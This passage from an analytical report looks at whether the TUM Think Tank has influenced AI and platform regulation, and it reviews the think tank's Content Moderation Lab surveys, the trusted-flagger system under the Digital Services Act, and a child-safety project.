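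His belief in a law that evolves is close to Gasser's, but the similarity is little evidence of who influenced whom. Zenner has worked for Voss since 2017, five years before the TUM Think Tank existed. European Forum Alpbach's *Kai Zenner*, a speaker profile for its 2026 conference, mentions the fellowship without a start date, so he may have become a fellow after the negotiations ended. Knowledge has probably flowed mostly from Brussels to Munich. That knowledge is still useful to a university, since few academics have watched a compromise text being drafted.

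### Contacts with the German and Bavarian governments

On 9 November 2024, Gasser discussed AI governance with Amélie Heldt of the German Chancellery at the Falling Walls conference. TUM organised the session but does not mention the TUM Think Tank in its account of the event. Heldt wanted lasting rules that were specific enough to apply but still adaptable, and she expected court rulings to shape how they work. Gasser contrasted Europe's binding law with softer approaches in Singapore and Brazil. He also criticised governments for regulating AI without clear goals for society.

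The panelists disagreed most sharply over how to design the law. TUM reported that Helmut Krcmar, founding dean of its Heilbronn campus, preferred separate rules for fields such as healthcare to rigid universal ones. The Omnibus later moved slightly toward his position in its treatment of machinery, though industry had many other advocates for such a change. Heldt also worried that the incoming Trump administration would neglect international cooperation and cut funding for bodies such as the OECD.

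The Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, visited the TUM Think Tank in February 2024 and met Gasser, Siewert and the researchers Fabienne Marco and Noha Lea Halim. According to TUM, they discussed the task force and the Quantum Social Lab. The visit shows that the think tank can get a minister's attention, but it is poor evidence of influence over AI law, because a science minister has ordinary reasons to visit a state university and the AI Act is EU legislation. When Blume spoke of "our Bavarian think tank for AI" five months later, he meant the MCML, as Rinner (2024) reported for Munich's Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität.

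### Workshops on AI in government and global rules

The TUM Think Tank has also hosted discussions that go beyond EU law. One workshop, which the Policy Innovation Lab at South Africa's Stellenbosch University described in July 2025, covered making policy with AI and for AI. The South African visitors were particularly interested in two TUM projects: the Civic Machines Lab, which studies how AI changes government and social norms, and the Government Innovation & Technology Initiative, which explores the use of AI in the public sector. The participants named were academics from Stellenbosch, Amsterdam and Munich who study policymaking, and they hoped to work together again.

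On 21 May 2026 the TUM Think Tank hosted a roundtable on global AI rules. TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence convened it with colleagues from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, the University of Vienna and the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute of Fundamental and Human Rights. The roundtable followed the TUM institute's work on a possible UN convention on AI, data and human rights.

Participants discussed whether global rules are still feasible when governments are drifting apart, and how to hold states to account for their own use of AI. They also considered whether AI requires courts and scholars to extend existing human rights, such as privacy. *AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape*, the organisers' summary from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, supports international frameworks based on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and concludes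 that AI governance has become a matter of international relations.

This is in tension with Gasser's warning against early harmonisation. The two views are compatible if a convention fixes basic rights and leaves countries free to choose their methods, but a detailed treaty would cause the lock-in he fears. The TUM Think Tank provided the venue and did not have to take a side.

### Evidence of influence on AI law

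There is no known record of the TUM Think Tank responding to a public consultation on the AI Act, of anyone testifying on its behalf at a parliamentary hearing, or of an official EU or German document on AI law citing its work. The Commission publishes responses to its consultations and the German parliament publishes experts' written statements, so the lack of records is some evidence that the think tank did not contribute in these ways. Gasser or his colleagues may well have given private advice, which would not appear in such records.

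*An EU landmark for AI governance* has 26 citations in Scopus, an index of scholarly literature, according to TUM's publication database. That is respectable for a short editorial and shows that Gasser's ideas have reached other academics, but it does not show that officials used the piece.

Any effect is more likely to be on how people apply the Act. For example, a company lawyer or a justice ministry official who attended "Comparing Notes" could have changed a contract or a procurement rule as a result. The organisers could find out by asking participants a year later, but they have published no such follow-up.

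## Research on platform rules and content moderation

The TUM Think Tank's best-documented research concerns online platforms, which the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates. Yannis Theocharis, professor of digital governance at the HfP, leads the think tank's Content Moderation Lab with Spyros Kosmidis, a political scientist at the University of Oxford. The lab has published a ten-country survey and, in 2026, two journal articles that draw on it.

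### Who decides what stays online

Content moderation means deciding what to do with posts that may break a platform's rules or the law. A platform can leave a post up, attach a warning, show it to fewer people, delete it or suspend the account. Software and human moderators share this work, and Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn (2025) write in *Inside content moderation* that this division of work repeatedly reaches its limits. Platforms outsource much of the work done by human moderators.

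Platforms also rely on users to report what the software misses. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen told the US Congress that, according to Facebook's own research, the company identified only 3–5% of the hateful content on its platform. AI has improved since then, so the figure is probably out of date. But user reports became more important in January 2025, when Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the US and rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations.

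The lab's work comes closest to AI in its discussion of detection software. Both of its 2026 articles mention automated moderation, and one notes that user reports help train the software, but neither studies posts written by generative AI.

The DSA mostly regulates procedure and leaves other laws to define which posts are illegal. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal content, explain to the author why they removed a post, and (except for small firms) handle complaints about such decisions. The law sets no fixed deadline for deletion, unlike Germany's earlier Network Enforcement Act.

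### The survey in ten countries

In October and November 2024, the polling firm Bilendi & Respondi ran the lab's online survey of 13,475 people in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, the UK and the US, with about 1,300 to 1,400 people in each country. The firm set quotas for age, gender and education so that each sample would resemble the country's population. The lab published the results in February 2025 as *Content Warning*.

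TUM called the study representative, which slightly overstates it. The study excluded people over 69, and online panels include few people who rarely use the internet. Quint et al. (2026), who later reused the German sample, describe it as "not fully representative", partly because the firm could not find enough highly educated people.

Respondents agreed most about incitement to violence, which 79% wanted platforms to remove, according to TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025). Support was highest in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia, at 86%, and even in the US it reached 63%. Only 17% of all respondents thought users should be allowed to post offensive content to criticise certain groups, with support ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the US.

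Support was weaker on questions that weren't about violence. Heise online's *Social media* reported that 45% thought regulation was the right way to restrict hate speech, with shares ranging from 32% in Sweden to 69% in France. Forty-four percent said people should be free to spread news that the government considers false. TUM's press release doesn't include the 45% or 44% figure.

The lab also asked people to weigh free speech against the harm it might cause, on a scale from 0 (free speech) to 100 (protection from harm). *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 56.3 for South Africa, 42.4 for the US and 37.4 for Sweden. Most countries' averages were near the middle, and opinions within each country differed widely.

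In another question, respondents chose between feeds "completely free of misinformation" because of moderation and feeds where anyone can post anything. In every country, most people leaned towards the moderated feed. The wording made that choice easy because it left out the fact that no real platform can remove all misinformation without also deleting some true posts.

People disagreed most about who should be mainly responsible for a safe environment on social media:

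| Mainly responsible | All respondents | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operators | 35% | 39% (Germany, UK, Brazil) | 29% (France, South Africa, Greece) |
| Individual citizens | 31% | 39% (Sweden) | 17% (Germany) |
| Governments | 30% | 37% (Germany, France) | 14% (Slovakia) |

Companies did better when respondents were asked who is in the best position to act against hate speech, with 43% choosing companies, 25% governments and 19% citizens.

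Fifty-nine percent of respondents considered rudeness, intolerance or hate unavoidable on social media, and 65% expected aggressive comments if they gave their views there. Theocharis spoke of "widespread resignation" and worried that people who get used to hate will come to treat it as normal.

### What the answers mean for regulation

Most survey respondents, including most Americans, wanted at least some limits on expression. This is good evidence against Elon Musk's claim that people want looser moderation, which he and Mark Zuckerberg have both defended in the name of free expression.

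The survey is much weaker evidence of support for a law such as the DSA than of support for moderation itself. Someone can want Facebook to delete threats and still oppose a law that forces it to do so. Fewer than a third of respondents gave governments the main responsibility. Incitement to violence is also the easy case, because most platforms already prohibit it. And majority opinion cannot settle how far free speech should go, since the right exists partly to protect opinions that most people dislike. In the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, Kosmidis said that political debate may suffer if governments do nothing, but that stepping in could violate democratic principles.

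Some of the same researchers had earlier found little demand for moderation among Americans, which also calls for caution. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) report two randomised experiments on incivility, intolerance and violent threats. This finding is compatible with the previous one if people want platforms to remove the worst posts and tolerate the rest, but then a survey's headline figure depends heavily on which posts it describes.

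### An experiment with one hateful post

*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), published in Scientific Reports, describes an experiment that measured what users want platforms to do. The lab's other 2026 article covers what users do themselves. The experiment came at the end of the survey questionnaire and involved the same 13,475 people, so its results are not an independent check on the survey.

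All respondents read the same short post, which called people "filthy animals" and demanded punishment. The researchers adapted it from an example of a violation in the guidelines of X, formerly Twitter. Respondents were randomly assigned an introduction saying that the post's author was attacking someone of a different ethnic group or skin colour, a different gender, or a different sexual orientation. They then chose whether to leave the post alone, add a warning, show it to fewer people, delete it or suspend the account.

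Overall, 72.4% of respondents chose deletion or suspension, and 6.9% would have done nothing. Support for deletion or suspension varied little by target, at 74.2% when the attack was about ethnicity and 69.2% when it was about gender. It varied far more by country, from 56.1% in the US to 82.1% in France.

In most countries, people on the right were less willing to delete or suspend. The gap between strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing respondents was 24 percentage points in the UK, but there was no clear gap in Slovakia or South Africa. Views on free speech and harm predicted the answers in all ten countries, with a gap of 30 points in the US and Sweden. This is not very surprising, because someone who has just said in a survey that protection from harm matters more than free speech is likely to want a hateful post removed.

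The researchers chose an extreme post without any context so that people in ten countries would react to the same thing. This made the experiment less realistic. Respondents learned from the introduction that the post was an attack and why the author had made it, whereas a moderator often has to work out whether a post is a threat, a joke or a quotation. The experiment cannot show how people would judge such borderline posts, which cause most of the arguments about moderation.

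### Who reports illegal posts

For *Bystanders and Reporters*, Quint et al. surveyed people who had actually reported a post, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on people's own claims that they had done so. The researchers worked with REspect!, a German reporting centre for online hate, which put a link to the survey in its automatic reply to anyone who filed a report. Between May 2024 and July 2025 they collected 699 usable responses, which they compared with those of the 1,353 Germans in the ten-country survey.

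The people who reported posts were unusually active in politics. In the previous year, 84% had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. They were well educated, 54% were men, and they placed themselves much further to the left than the general sample. They also cared more about protection from harm. Their average age was 47, close to the German sample's 46, although the article describes them as older.

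Only 18% of the people who turned to REspect! had reported an attack on themselves, while 39% had reported one on a group to which they did not belong. The most common motive was civic duty, at 35%. People mainly used REspect! because they thought that platforms, especially Facebook and X, ignored their reports.

The main weakness is that only 5–11% of those who received the link each month took part, and they were probably the most committed. The political comparison is also rough, because the general sample used a left–right scale and the people recruited through REspect! used a liberal–conservative one. In Germany "liberal" often refers to supporters of free markets, so some may have read the scale differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap because it is so large. After the news about REspect!'s new official status, attackers also targeted the survey, and the researchers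 removed 156 false responses.

Quint et al. conclude that a system built on user reports may mainly serve a narrow, politically active group and miss harm that this group does not notice. They recommend making reporting easier and more transparent. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states, funded the survey of REspect! users through an impact study.

### How a report reaches a platform

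A user who sees a threat on Instagram can report it to the platform, either for breaking the platform's own rules or as illegal content under the DSA. The legal route is harder. In a study by Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate, participants abandoned 27% of their DSA reports but only 4% of reports under platform rules. About a third of those who gave up no longer knew how to continue.

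The user can also send the post to REspect!, run by the youth foundation Jugendstiftung Baden-Württemberg. REspect! supports victims, passes potentially criminal posts to the police and asks platforms to remove illegal ones. On 1 October 2024 the Bundesnetzagentur, which coordinates DSA enforcement in Germany, made REspect! the country's first trusted flagger (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024). REspect! covers hate speech, terrorist propaganda and other violent content, according to the foundation (Jugendstiftung Baden-Württemberg, 2025).

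A platform must give a trusted flagger's report priority and decide on it without undue delay, but it may leave the post up. Some platforms already prioritised reports from chosen organisations before the DSA made this compulsory across the EU. According to a Bundestag document, Germany had four trusted flaggers by mid-2025: REspect!, the victim support organisation HateAid, the federation of consumer organisations and an association of online retailers.

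At its December 2024 workshop on toxic speech, the TUM Think Tank discussed this system with some of the people who deal with it. Besides the Bavarian authorities, the partners included Das NETTZ and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue Germany, which studies extremism. In a session on reporting harmful content, Quint and colleagues used REspect!'s work and their own survey results, and participants looked for ways to help users and make platforms more accountable. Quint describes the plan for the session, but not any proposals that came out of it.

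The Bavarian justice ministry had already been involved for almost two years. On 31 January 2023, the state's justice minister, Georg Eisenreich, and Urs Gasser moderated a public discussion on the DSA with a prosecutor, a HateAid lawyer and a Google policy analyst. At a workshop at the TUM Think Tank the next day, a ministry official and the prosecutor opened a session on applying the new law. According to TUM's *Rebooting Social Media*, participants debated how to preserve the stricter parts of the old German law. Prosecutors and victims still saw moderation inside the large platforms as a "black box".

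### The free-speech objection to trusted flaggers

Critics of trusted flaggers fear that these state-approved organisations will get lawful opinions deleted. The Bundesnetzagentur's guide for applicants gave them some reason for concern, because its examples of possible illegal content included content with "negative effects on civil discourse", which is far too vague to describe an offence. One critic, Christoph Lütge, founding director of TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, was quoted in a parliamentary question as speaking of an unconstitutional "censorship system" aimed at content that is not illegal.

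REspect!'s funding adds to the suspicion. Euronews (2025) reported that up to 95% of it comes from the government, much of that through a family ministry programme for democracy. An organisation that depends on a ministry may be reluctant to annoy it, and some of the posts REspect! assesses will be about the government. The lab's findings also suggest that, even if REspect! applies the law evenly, it may mostly receive posts that left-leaning people found offensive.

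In its reply, printed by the Bundestag, the federal government stressed that organisations have to apply to become trusted flaggers; the regulator does not select them. More importantly, trusted flaggers cannot delete anything and may use their status only to report illegal content. They must also publish an annual report on their work, and the regulator can withdraw their status if they repeatedly send platforms poor reports. A user whose post is removed can complain to the platform, turn to an independent dispute body or go to court.

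These safeguards make the charge of state censorship hard to sustain, but platforms still face pressure to delete posts. A company risks trouble with the regulator if it ignores a trusted flagger, but usually risks only an annoyed user if it deletes a lawful post. Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* describes a study in which most deleted comments were legal. But platforms and page owners often delete lawful comments under their own rules, so the result does not show that trusted flaggers caused the deletions. Having independent lawyers check a random sample of REspect!'s reports would be a better test.

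### Frontiers in Digital Child Safety

The TUM Think Tank has also worked on how to make platforms safer for children. Gasser and Sandra Cortesi, a TUM professor who studies young people's participation in digital life, coordinated the project *Frontiers in Digital Child Safety* there, with researchers from Harvard and the University of Zurich. More than 40 experts from universities, children's rights organisations and non-profits took part, according to Becker (2026).

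The group's 2025 report argues that digital services should be designed around children's rights, agency and well-being. A member of the working group says in ConnectSafely's *New Report* that companies too often base safety features on what adults assume about children. The project leaders and colleagues extended the argument in the journal *Science* in 2026, when Australia had already banned children under 16 from social media. According to TUM's *Better design instead of blanket bans*, they argue that general bans and age limits fall short and that companies should build in safety from the start.

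TUM's *Frontiers in Digital Child Safety* discloses that Apple funded the project, and thanks Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple privacy executive, among others for "insightful collaboration". Apple sells phones to families and runs an app store, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate children's access to apps. Better design leaves companies more freedom than a ban does. The argument for better design may be right, and nothing suggests that Apple dictated it, but a government that uses the report to decide on an age limit should also consult research that no technology company has funded.
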